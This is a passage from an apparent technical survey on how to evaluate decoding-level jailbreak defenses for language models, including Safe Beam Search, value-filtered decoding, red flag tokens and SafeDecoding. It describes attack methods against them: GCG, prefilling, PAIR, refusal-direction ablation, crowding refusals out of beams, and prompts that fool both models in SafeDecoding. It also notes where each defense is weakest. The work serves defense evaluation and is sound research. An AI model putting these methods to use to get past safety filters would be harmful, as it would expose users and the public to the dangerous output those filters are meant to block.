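*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got around every one using only known techniques. They didn't select the defenses for being easy to break, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate for all published defenses. The designers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

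The designers' own adaptive attacks had failed for ordinary reasons. One defense blends each picture with 15 other images and averages the classifier's logits over the blends. Without it, the classifier was 42.5 percent accurate under attack. The designers reported 63.4 percent with the defense against an attacker who ignored it, and about 57 percent against one who adapted. Tramèr and colleagues thought this drop was suspiciously small. They found from the code that the designers had run several separate attacks, each of which ignored the blending, and averaged the finished pictures, which doesn't produce a strong attack. When they included the blending in every step of a single attack, accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, close to the 42.5 percent without the defense.

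Another team "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected its defense to hold. In this defense, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and a separate detector for that label accepts or rejects the picture. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong label's detector was most confident. That could be the cat detector even when the classifier said "dog" and only the dog detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time and targeted both the classifier and that label's detector. With the detectors set to reject 5 percent of ordinary pictures, accuracy under attack fell from 30 percent to 11 percent. Using twice as many steps and ten restarts lowered it by only one more point, so they thought they were close to the true figure.

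A third defense required a picture to pass two checks, where passing one made it harder to pass the other. Its designers tested it with an attack that combined four goals into one formula, which was very hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original for a picture that passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy to zero. In their experience, simple attacks work better partly because the tester can see why they fail. Similarly, an attack on a language-model service that stacks several filters may fail because of its own complexity if it uses a separate term for each filter.

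Tramèr and colleagues also warn against copying their attacks. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. A long list of defeated attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defense works, unless the testers chose some of them with that defense in mind.

### Standard suites and automated attackers

AutoAttack, the package of four fixed attacks that exposed weaknesses in many image defenses, was designed to make testing depend less on the tester's skill. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One maximizes the usual loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, so it avoids the rounding problem that made defensive distillation look strong. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that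 help. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, and in all nine cases they again found lower accuracy than the designers had reported.

They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum. Tramèr and colleagues agree that it is only a minimum. On two of the four defenses that both teams tested, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while hand-made attacks broke the defense completely. It also can't run directly on detectors that reject inputs. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench had by then ranked more than 120 models. It listed each model's AutoAttack score beside the best known estimate of its accuracy, so a later tailored attack can correct the estimate.

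Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but that conclusion looks much less safe now. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave language-model agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of image defenses and asked them to write attacks. The best agent broke 21 percent of them, and in a later version from the same year, a group of agents together broke 37 percent. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing attack methods, and argues that such automated research should be the minimum for testing any defense. An agent that reads a defense's code and revises its attack does what the definition of an adaptive attack requires, so a team's lack of expertise is now a weaker excuse for not running such a test.

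### A defense that passes the usual checks

Other teams began to treat the absence of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defense, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise inside a network, in amounts the network learns during training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

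Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, some with the noise and some without. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the network without noise was 50.9 percent accurate and one of the noisy networks was 60.6 percent accurate. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step to cancel out the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5 percent, below that of the network without noise.

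The checks missed this because the noise weakened the gradients without destroying them. For instance, PGD still did better than a one-step attack, which left 71.2 percent accuracy, so the most obvious sign was absent. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the checks, but concede that some cases may still go undetected. Sampling tokens during decoding could have the same effect, with attacks that mostly behave as they should but do worse than they could.

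### Counting successes prompt by prompt

Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different 20 of 100 harmful requests. Each attack has an ASR of 20 percent, but an attacker who can try all three gets a harmful answer to 60 requests, so the defense's ASR is 60 percent. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) state the principle that the attacker may use any attack and needs only one to work. Their paper covers a related threat, instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

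Let *s*(*a*, *i*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds on request *i*, and 0 if it fails. With *n* requests, the right figure is

ASR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₐ *s*(*a*, *i*).

The maximum is inside the sum, so each request counts as broken if any attack breaks it. Averaging each attack's results first and then taking the highest average gives maxₐ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*(*a*, *i*), which is 20 percent in the example. If the three attacks had all succeeded on the same 20 requests, both formulas would give 20 percent. If a table lists only each attack's average, readers can't tell these cases apart, and the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

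For images, using several attacks together often lowers accuracy only slightly more than the best single attack does, as Carlini and colleagues note. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 20.4 percent under the best single attack and 18.5 percent under all four together. Jailbreaks vary more in kind, from role-play to strings of gibberish, so there may be less overlap in the cases where they succeed.

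### Who runs the decoder

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without a decoding-level defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describe the same limit for other safeguards on downloadable models. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that someone with the weights can also retrain the model, which no filter on its output prevents.

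The realistic setting is a hosted service whose design the attacker knows. If the service runs a public model, the attacker can download the same weights, rebuild the defense from the published description, and practice on their own hardware with full access to gradients. They only need to send the service the finished prompt. White-box tests are therefore more realistic than they may sound. If the model is private, the attacker has to practice on a similar public model or query the service. The operator can limit those queries and close accounts, and a paper that relies on such limits should state how many attempts it assumes.

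### Seven questions for a decoding-level defense

1. **Does the paper state what the attacker knows?** Besides the attacker's access to the model, the paper should say whether the attacker knew the defense, including its thresholds and any extra classifier. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a test plan for systems that supervise AI agents, specifies that the attacker knows the policy, and also sets out beforehand what success or failure would mean.

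2. **Did the attack face the whole defended system?** Every filter, restart and final check should be on. An attack on the filter alone may find text that the filter passes but the model would never write. An attack on the model alone may find answers that the filter would stop.

3. **Did the attack take account of the defense's own signal?** A decoding-level defense acts on something it measures, such as a risk score or the probability of a refusal. An attack that ignores this signal gets past the defense only by luck. If the testers say they adapted an attack but it did no better than the original, they should explain why.

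4. **Did the testers raise the effort until the results leveled off?** Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the ASR rises. Attacks on images usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps when they have gradients, but may need over 100,000 queries without them. With language models, the number of tries per request matters too, as Luo and Han's plain requests to Vicuna showed.

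5. **Did they combine several attacks per prompt?** The attacks should differ in kind, since two versions of the same search tend to fail together. If the paper lists which requests each attack broke, readers can work out the combined figure themselves.

6. **Did anyone check the judge?** *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four models gave under attack. The judges did little better than chance. The humans had labeled only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, so these were harder cases than usual, but they are also the cases that determine a reported ASR. Repeated tries make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers to the same request will produce at least one false success 87 percent of the time. Errors can also flatter a defense, because one that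 changes how a model writes may produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognize.

7. **Can others test the defense?** They need the code, the settings, any trained classifier and the exact model. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the 2018 image defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing their security. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one set out to retest earlier ones.

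## Filtering beams and steering by harmfulness tags

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at every step, so a developer can make it safer by discarding the dangerous ones. But it is hard to tell which are dangerous when they are only a few words long. The model may be able to judge this, since it has read a great deal of harmful and harmless text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express that judgment as the probability of a special token, and wrote a version of beam search that uses that probability to decide which candidates to discard.

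### A token that marks unsafe text

The team trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Two classifiers rated web text for risk on a scale from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher rating. They inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, only in unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5 percent of the passage's length. Because a language model learns to predict what comes next in its training data, this one learned to predict the tag only in unsafe text. The team also tried rates of 3 and 10 percent, but 5 percent gave the lowest ASR.

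The insertion rate limits how high the tag's probability should go. Because the tag is inserted at random positions, about once in 20 tokens, a model that assigns a passage a 100 percent chance of being unsafe should still give the tag a probability of only about 0.05. If the model assigns a 40 percent chance, the tag's probability should be 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. These figures assume a model that predicts its training data perfectly, and later fine-tuning may change them. Still, a tag probability of 0.04 is probably a strong warning, even though the number is small.

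The tag's reliability also depends on the ratings used to assign it. Llama 3.1-8B, which the team tried as a rater, gave an article about motorized sunglasses a harmfulness score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation. The team chose other classifiers, but it preferred false alarms to misses, and the final pair still overrated some harmless text. False alarms make the tag a less precise signal of harm, but misses are worse for safety because they teach the model that certain kinds of harmful text carry no tag.

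### Safe Beam Search, step by step

At each step, Safe Beam Search does the following:

1. It extends each of its *k* candidate texts by the *N* most probable next tokens.
2. It runs the model on each extended text and reads off the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the extended texts with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the other half, it keeps the *k* texts with the highest overall probability.

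This example uses the same four-token vocabulary, and the search can keep two candidates. It has kept *Sure* and *Sorry* and extends each with three alternative next tokens, which makes six texts. The tag probabilities are invented.

| Text | Probability | Tag probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry but | .26 | .002 | Kept |
| Sure here | .20 | .040 | Discarded as risky |
| Sure but | .13 | .015 | Discarded as risky |
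| Sure Sorry | .07 | .006 | Kept |
| Sorry here | .04 | .008 | Passes the filter, but too improbable |
| Sorry Sure | .02 | .020 | Discarded as risky |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "Sorry but" and "Sure here". The filter removes "Sure here", and the much less probable "Sure Sorry" takes its place. Filtering requires some extra computation, because the model has to process all six texts before the search can choose two, while ordinary beam search needs to process only the two it keeps.

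Now suppose that a jailbreak has worked, the model is partway through a harmful answer, and all six texts continue it.

| Text | Probability | Tag probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .24 | .049 | Discarded as risky |
| B | .18 | .048 | Discarded as risky |
| C | .12 | .046 | Discarded as risky |
| D | .08 | .045 | Kept |
| E | .05 | .044 | Kept |
| F | .03 | .042 | Passes the filter, but too improbable |

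By the earlier calculation, the model assigns each of these texts at least an 84 percent probability of being unsafe. The search still keeps two of them, because it only compares the texts with each other and always keeps half, however dangerous they are. The user therefore gets the harmful answer in slightly less natural wording.

The relative cut might still help over many steps, if keeping the less risky half each time makes the text gradually more harmless. But that requires the model to generate safer continuations. The filter can't keep a refusal that isn't among the *N* most probable next tokens. Late in an answer, the candidates also share nearly all their words, so small differences in their tag probabilities may mean very little.

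With a harmless request, by contrast, the search throws out three of the six texts even if all six have tag probabilities below .001, and those three may include the best one.

### A fixed threshold instead of a relative cut

Value-filtered decoding avoids both problems by using a fixed threshold. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, score each possible next token by its "value", the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model adds that token and then continues as usual. The decoder removes every token whose value is below a threshold *c* and rescales the others so that their probabilities add up to 1:

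π꜀(*y*) = π(*y*) / *Z* if *V*(*y*) ≥ *c*, and 0 otherwise.

Here π(*y*) is the model's own probability for token *y*, *V*(*y*) is the token's value, and *Z* is the total probability of the tokens that pass.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose the values are .20 for *Sure*, .98 for *Sorry*, .30 for *here* and .70 for *but*, and the threshold is .5. Only *Sorry* and *but* pass, with a total probability of .41. Dividing by .41 raises *Sorry* from .33 to .80 and *but* from .08 to .20. On a harmless request, every token might have a value above .97, in which case the filter would remove nothing and the model's output would not change.

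Einbinder and colleagues designed the method with harmless requests in mind, and they prove a limit on how often it interferes needlessly. If the model answers every prompt safely with the same probability *p*, the filter disturbs at most this share of the answers that would have been safe without it:

*c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *p* at 95 percent, the limit is about 5 percent for a threshold of 0.5 and 47 percent for a threshold of 0.9, so an operator who wants a strict filter may have to accept many needless changes.

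The value also concerns the whole answer, while the tag in Safe Beam Search indicates only whether the text will look unsafe one token from now. This difference could matter a lot for models like Llama-2-7B, which was slow to show signs of a jailbreak in the TrajGuard experiments.

If every possible token is unsafe, they all fall below the threshold, so the decoder has nothing to choose from and *Z* in the formula is zero. Einbinder and colleagues assume that at least one token always passes, which they call a mild assumption if the threshold isn't too high. With exact values it is very mild. The value of a text is the average of the values of its possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities (.51 in the example). If a text is at or above the threshold, at least one of its continuations must be too, so the decoder can run out of choices only on the very first token. Every finished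 answer would also be safe, since a complete answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't.

But nobody has exact values, so the decoder has to rely on estimates from a trained classifier. These may all fall below the threshold midway through an answer, so a real service needs a fallback, such as ending with a fixed refusal. Estimates that are too high are more dangerous. If a jailbreak raises the estimate for *Sure* from .20 to .55, *Sure* passes the filter and the decoder picks it 52 percent of the time.

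Einbinder and colleagues do analyze errors in the estimates. If no estimate is off by more than .1 and the threshold is .5, the filter can misjudge only tokens whose true values are between .4 and .6. If there are no such tokens, it works as well as it would with exact values. They compare this with a common alternative that multiplies each token's probability by *e* to the power λ*V*, where λ sets the strength. With λ at 10, errors of the same size could shift up to 46 percent of the probability to the wrong tokens. The paper calls these errors "adversarial", meaning the worst errors within a limit fixed in advance. An attacker would look for prompts on which the classifier is off by much more than .1, and the analysis puts no limit on how large those errors can be.

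### Where the reduction in ASR came from

Maini and colleagues measured ASR at three points in training. A model without chat training continues text instead of answering questions, so they first tested the models on harmful requests rewritten as unfinished passages. An ordinary model continued 44 percent of these passages harmfully, while the safety-pretrained model continued 11 percent harmfully. They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which brought ASR close to zero for every version.

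The models differed again after one more round of training, on a set of grade-school math problems called GSM8K. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this can still weaken a model's refusals. The ordinary model's attack success rate rose to 38.8 percent, while the best safety-pretrained model's was 8.4 percent.

Most of the 30-point difference comes from the training data. The team added its measures one at a time and repeated the test after the math training.

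| What the model learned from in pretraining | ASR after math training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus risky text rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why certain things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the harmfulness tag | about 8% |

Removing all the risky text made the model worse, perhaps because it never learned how to respond to harmful requests. The rewritten text, refusals and lessons together lowered the ASR by about 19 points from the ordinary model's, and the tag accounts for the remaining reduction of about 12 points.

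Those 12 points shouldn't be credited to Safe Beam Search, because Maini and colleagues report that the safety-pretrained models did much better than ordinary ones both with and without it. A good part of the protection was therefore already in the weights. They attribute the last drop to the tag's presence in the pretraining data, which they think helps the model keep safe and unsafe text apart internally. These results are good evidence that their training data helps, but much weaker evidence that filtering beams does.

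They also argue that the tag has to be there from the start. A model trained with the tag only during instruction tuning had an ASR of about 30 percent after the math training, nearly four times as high. However, they say that model had "standard pretraining". If this means ordinary web text, it also lacked the rewritten passages, refusals and lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tag's effect. The right baseline would then be 38.8 percent, and adding the tag late would have helped somewhat.

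The changes to the training data had little effect on average scores across nine standard tests, which were 42.8 percent with ordinary data and 42.9 percent with the full mixture without the tag. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, but its results section finds no increase on 300 harmless requests that sound alarming.

None of these tests involves an attacker who knows about the tag, such as one who searches for prompts that keep its probability low. The harmful requests come from four public benchmarks, and "attack success" here means that the model complied. Training on math problems happens in practice and is worth testing, but it isn't an attack.

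Defeating Safe Beam Search may not even require such an informed attack. The defense always keeps half of its candidates, so a jailbreak can succeed without affecting the tag if it makes refusals too improbable to be among them. GCG already tends to make refusals less likely, since it searches for strings that make the model start by agreeing. Running GCG unchanged would have been a useful test of this defense.

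### The red flag token

Fine-tuning can also teach an existing chat model to mark its own harmful answers. The red flag token, proposed in 2025, is a new token that the model learns to produce whenever its answer is harmful or about to become so. The designers fine-tuned small Llama, Mistral and Phi models to do this, each on a single graphics processor.

The training loss has three parts:

- Inside harmful answers, the model pays a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the flag. The penalty is 4.6 at a probability of .01 and 0.7 at .5.
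- After a flag, the model pays for any difference between its next-token probabilities and those of the original model.
- On harmless conversations, it pays for any difference from the original model at all. This part carries the most weight.

The differences are measured by KL divergence, a standard way to calculate how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two sets are the same.

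Keeping the rest of the answer the same preserves the model's usefulness, but it also means that the model continues with a harmful answer much as before after raising the flag. The defense therefore assumes that a provider runs the model, watches for the flag, hides it from the user and cuts off the answer. The reset token in "Stopping or undoing an answer midway" works differently, because the model learns to follow it with a refusal.

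The provider can read the flag's probability at each position and act when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for the model to draw the flag. Suppose the probability is .10 at each of the 30 tokens of a harmful answer. The model would finish the answer without drawing the flag 4 percent of the time, so an attacker who collected 16 such answers would have about an even chance of finding one with no flag. A threshold of .05 would catch all 16.

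This signal is also easier to attack than a filter that discards beams. The flag's probability changes smoothly with the model's logits, with no rounding or sorting step, so a tester with the weights can compute its gradient and include it in an attack's objective.

The designers tested the flag against a wider range of attacks than Maini and colleagues used:

- **Prefilling** lets the user write the first words of the model's answer, so that it starts out already complying. The flag held up well, probably because the model can raise it at any point and doesn't have to refuse at the beginning.
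- **PAIR** uses a second language model to rewrite a request until it works. The flag held up well here too.
- **Repeated sampling** drew up to 16 answers per request.
- **GCG** did considerably worse than against the original model, but it still got past the flag often enough that the designers list it as a limitation.
- **Continuous attacks** change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without having to correspond to any real words.
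- **Refusal-direction ablation** removes from the model's activations the pattern most associated with refusing.

The last two attacks require control over the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have. The designers included such attacks to show that enough access defeats the flag, and they advise against relying on the flag alone.

In their usual form, though, all six attacks try to make the model comply without also trying to suppress the flag. Ablation, for example, disables refusals, which this defense doesn't depend on. The attacks have generous access but aren't designed for this defense. An attack that also penalized the flag's probability would presumably succeed more often, but only an experiment could show by how much.

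The designers also partly address the complaint that tags learned late are brittle. They store the flag training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a provider can add back after someone has fine-tuned the model. In one test, math training raised a Llama model's GSM8K score from 24.1 to 61.0 percent, and the score was 62.2 percent after the adapter was added, so the repair didn't undo the math training. Maini and colleagues didn't include this repair in their comparison, so their figure of 30 percent doesn't show how well the red flag token would do with it.

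### Applying the seven questions

The first of the seven questions in "What counts as a test by an attacker who knows the defense" is what the attacker knows. Maini and colleagues don't have an attacker in that sense. In Einbinder and colleagues' theory, prompts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, as in a static evaluation. The red flag tests provide much more information about the attacker's access than about whether the attacker was trying to beat the flag.

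It is easy to tell whether an attack faced the whole system with Safe Beam Search, because the method produces a finished answer that anyone can score. With the red flag token, it depends on the provider. If the service shows tokens as the model generates them and the flag comes at token 30, the user has already seen the first 29. Counting a flagged answer as blocked is accurate only if the service holds back the tokens before the flag.

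The biggest gap in testing is attacks on the defense's own signal, which would differ for each of the three defenses. Against the red flag token, the attacker has to get a harmful answer while keeping the flag's probability low. Against value-filtered decoding, the attacker has to fool a classifier that estimates, at every token, how the answer will end. Against Safe Beam Search, the attacker may only need to crowd refusals out of the beams. On paper, that makes Safe Beam Search the weakest of the three designs, although a low threshold on the tag's probability, with a refusal as the fallback, would fix the obvious flaw. The threshold would have to be around 0.02 or 0.03 because the tag appears so rarely in training.

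Taking 16 samples per request is better than taking one, but it may be too few to show where the results level off. Luo and Han's success rate on Vicuna was still rising well past 16. The attacks on the red flag token at least differ in kind, so combining their results for each request would be informative. Maini and colleagues used a single procedure, math training. Running it for longer would show how durable the model's earlier training is, but it wouldn't test the decoder any harder.

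Counting red flag tokens doesn't require a person or a model to decide whether an answer is harmful, which the token's designers say makes judging easier. A judge still has to read the unflagged answers, because a missing flag is a failure only if the answer is harmful, and an attack that confuses the model into writing nonsense may also suppress the flag. The designers used GPT-4o to judge whether a response was the start of a harmful answer, which is a looser standard than whether the finished answer would help anyone.

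All this would be fairly easy to test. Maini and colleagues released their model, training data and risk classifier, and Einbinder and colleagues published their code along with a faster version for practical use. The safety-pretrained model has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it runs on an ordinary graphics card. A tester could compare attacks that ignore the tag with attacks that target it, and turn Safe Beam Search on and off to measure what the decoder adds.

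## Shifting token probabilities toward refusal

Safe Beam Search can't keep a refusal if the model assigns it too low a probability. SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes refusals more probable. It runs a second copy of the model, trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the original and shifts the original's token probabilities toward the copy's. It does this only for the first two tokens of an answer, and the original model generates the rest by itself.

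### How SafeDecoding combines two models

Xu and colleagues call the second copy the expert. They collected 36 harmful requests, had the model write two refusals to each, used GPT-4 to discard any answer that didn't clearly refuse, and fine-tuned the copy on the rest. This took less than a minute per model.

At each of the first two steps, SafeDecoding takes the *k* most probable tokens from each model and increases *k* until the two lists share at least five tokens. It then chooses among the shared tokens only. The aim is to keep the original's good answers to harmless requests and the expert's refusals of harmful ones. Each shared token *x* gets a score:

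*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + α(*p*′(*x*) − *p*(*x*)),

where *p* is the original model's probability, *p*′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength. With α at 0 the score is the original's probability, and with α at 1 it is the expert's. Above 1, the score goes past the expert, further in the direction that the fine-tuning moved it.

Suppose a jailbreak has made *Sure* the original's favorite, while the expert prefers *I*, the usual first word of "I cannot".

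| Token | Original | Expert | Score, α = 0.9 | Normalized | Score, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sure* | .80 | .10 | .17 | .21 | −1.30 |
| *I* | .05 | .70 | .635 | .79 | 2.00 |

The paper sets α to 3, which makes the score of *Sure* negative. It says only that it normalizes the scores to add up to 1, which doesn't turn a negative score into a probability. This doesn't affect the main experiments, because greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, *I*. Sampling, however, needs a rule for turning scores into probabilities. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions softmax as one option, which would give *I* 96 percent and *Sure* 4 percent. Xu and colleagues found that sampling raised the ASR slightly because suppressed tokens sometimes came up again, so their program presumably leaves such tokens some probability.

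### Why two tokens seemed enough

GCG's designers found that if a model begins by agreeing to a request, it usually goes on to fulfill it. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a defender could likewise concentrate on the first tokens of the response. Correcting every token would also take longer and make the model too cautious with harmless requests.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why the beginning of an answer matters. They compared the probabilities that a chat model and the same model before safety training gave to each token of harmful answers. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin. Starting answers with a refusal was also nearly enough to make a model safe without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B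 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of test requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

They attribute this to the training data. People write examples that refuse at once, not examples that give half the instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always refuses immediately is almost never penalized for how it would have continued a harmful answer.

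An attacker can use the same finding. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42 percent of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57 percent. SafeDecoding restores the refusal only at the start of the response. An attacker who knows this can use prefilling, if the service allows it, or look for prompts where the model complies despite a cautious opening. The second failure happens even when nobody is trying to cause it. Xu and colleagues report that the model first refused and then agreed in 31 of 250 responses.

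Models may be better at detecting harmful text than at avoiding writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if the tokens that normally introduce the model's turn are inserted partway through an answer, the resulting activations clearly separate harmful text from harmless text. The separation is clearer in longer answers. Newer models probably still depend heavily on their first words, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that all the refusals it collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "I". This finding shows how uniform refusals are, but it doesn't measure how easily a model abandons one.

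### The original results

SafeDecoding stopped nearly all the attacks on Vicuna. The table below includes AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation and selection, and DeepInception, a ready-made prompt template.

| Attack on Vicuna | No defense | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% |

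The expert accounts for most of this protection, but it scored 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, because it also refused harmless requests. SafeDecoding scored 6.63, close to the undefended model's 6.70, and took 7 percent more time per token. So the main benefit of combining the models is gaining the expert's refusals with very little loss of usefulness.

SafeDecoding did much worse on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training. PAIR's success rate fell only from 82 to 64 percent, and DeepInception still succeeded every time. Xu and colleagues had to instruct Dolphin to refuse before they could collect any refusals for training its expert.

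The ASR comes from a judge that counts an attack as failed if the answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot", even if the model then complies. This is a serious problem for a method designed to produce such phrases. On Vicuna, though, GPT-4 also rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the average under GCG fell from 4.7 to 1.12, so most of the improvement there is real.

### An attack that works against itself

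Xu and colleagues say that they generated GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts "for each model", using the settings from the original papers, and they published the prompts as a fixed collection. They therefore appear to have optimized the attacks on the undefended models and then replayed them against SafeDecoding, which makes these transfer attacks. The other jailbreaks were existing templates and datasets, and none of the attacks was designed for SafeDecoding.

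This matters more than usual because, under this formula, optimizing an attack against the original model can make the defended system more likely to refuse. With α at 3, the formula simplifies to *P* = 3*p*′ − 2*p*, so a higher probability in the original model lowers a token's score. For example, if more optimization raises the original model's probability for *Sure* from .80 to .95 but leaves the expert's at .10, the score of *Sure* falls from −1.30 to −1.60.

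An adaptive attack would have to include the expert in its objective. If a jailbreak prompt produces the same token probabilities in both models, *p*′ equals *p* and the correction disappears, whatever the value of α. The attack can also work when the probabilities differ. If the original model gives *Sure* a probability .75 higher than *I*, *Sure* still wins as long as the expert gives it a lead of more than .50. The formula doesn't show how hard such prompts are to find, but PAIR prompts written for plain Vicuna already succeeded against the expert 18 percent of the time.

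Xu and colleagues expected new attacks and proposed choosing α and the number of protected tokens at random. Kerckhoffs's principle allows these random values to be kept secret, and randomizing them could hinder an attack tuned to one setting. It wouldn't help against a prompt that jailbreaks both models, since α then has no effect.

### Retests by other teams

Several teams have since run SafeDecoding as a baseline for their own methods. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used prompts from familiar attacks as well as prefilling. Gu and colleagues, who propose forcing the response to start with a token that typically opens a refusal, ran eight attacks. One was ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included large "uncensored" models, whose safety training had been deliberately removed.

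| Tested by | Model | Attack | No defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and Cheng | Vicuna | GCG | 86% | 0% |
| Wang, Zhu and Cheng | Vicuna | Prefilling, 20 tokens | 69% | 69% |
| Gu and colleagues | Vicuna | ReNeLLM | 100% | 98% |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 78% | 50% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | Average of seven | 68% | 13% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama3-8B, uncensored | Average of seven | 63% | 3% |
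| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama3-70B, uncensored | Average of seven | 90% | 71% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-72B, uncensored | Average of seven | 88% | 79% |

The first row confirms the original result with a language model as the judge, so the result wasn't produced by keyword matching. The second row shows that SafeDecoding gave no protection once an answer had started harmfully. Prefilling wasn't designed to defeat SafeDecoding, but it bypasses the start of the answer, which is the only part SafeDecoding changes. Xu and colleagues considered only attackers who choose the prompt, so this doesn't contradict their results, but a company that offers prefilling shouldn't rely on the defense.

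The failures on the largest models are harder to interpret. Removing safety training can't fully explain them, because SafeDecoding worked well on the uncensored 8B model. Wang, Liu and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from tuning SafeDecoding's settings extensively, and they were comparing it with their own method. They also got an ASR of 2 percent for ReNeLLM on Qwen2-7B, while Gu and colleagues got 82 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The models, prompts and settings all differed, so either number could be unrepresentative.

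SafeDecoding doesn't always work on new kinds of models either. Gu and colleagues found that on Gemma-2 it often ended the answer before writing anything useful. Long, Wang and colleagues (*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, 2025) applied it to LLaVA-1.5, which accepts images as well as text. The share of harmful requests with images that the 7B model blocked rose only from 6 to 8 percent on one test set, but from 14 to 31 percent on another.

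Wang, Zhu and Cheng also measured how often Llama-2-7B refused XSTest's harmless questions. Keyword matching classified 65.6 percent of the answers as refusals with SafeDecoding and 26.8 percent without it. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures were 28.4 and 20.0 percent. SafeDecoding seems to often make a model start with refusal words and then answer anyway. If a model did this on a harmful request, the attack would succeed, but keyword matching would count the answer as a refusal.

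All these retests used stored prompts, existing attacks or prefilling. They show that SafeDecoding's results don't carry over to every model and attack, but none tested the defense against an attacker who optimizes prompts against both of its models.

### SecDecoding: a safety signal from two small models

SafeDecoding needs a fine-tuned copy of the model it protects, which is expensive for a model with 70 billion parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues use two small models instead, with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters. One is an ordinary small model, and the other is the same model after safety fine-tuning. The difference between their logits becomes a correction to the large model's logits:

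new logit = large model's logit + αₜ × (tuned small model's logit − ordinary small model's logit).

Since this happens before softmax, negative values cause no trouble. The strength αₜ changes from token to token:

αₜ = 10 × (1 − *e*^(−10*d*ₜ)) × *e*^(−0.05(*t* − 1)).

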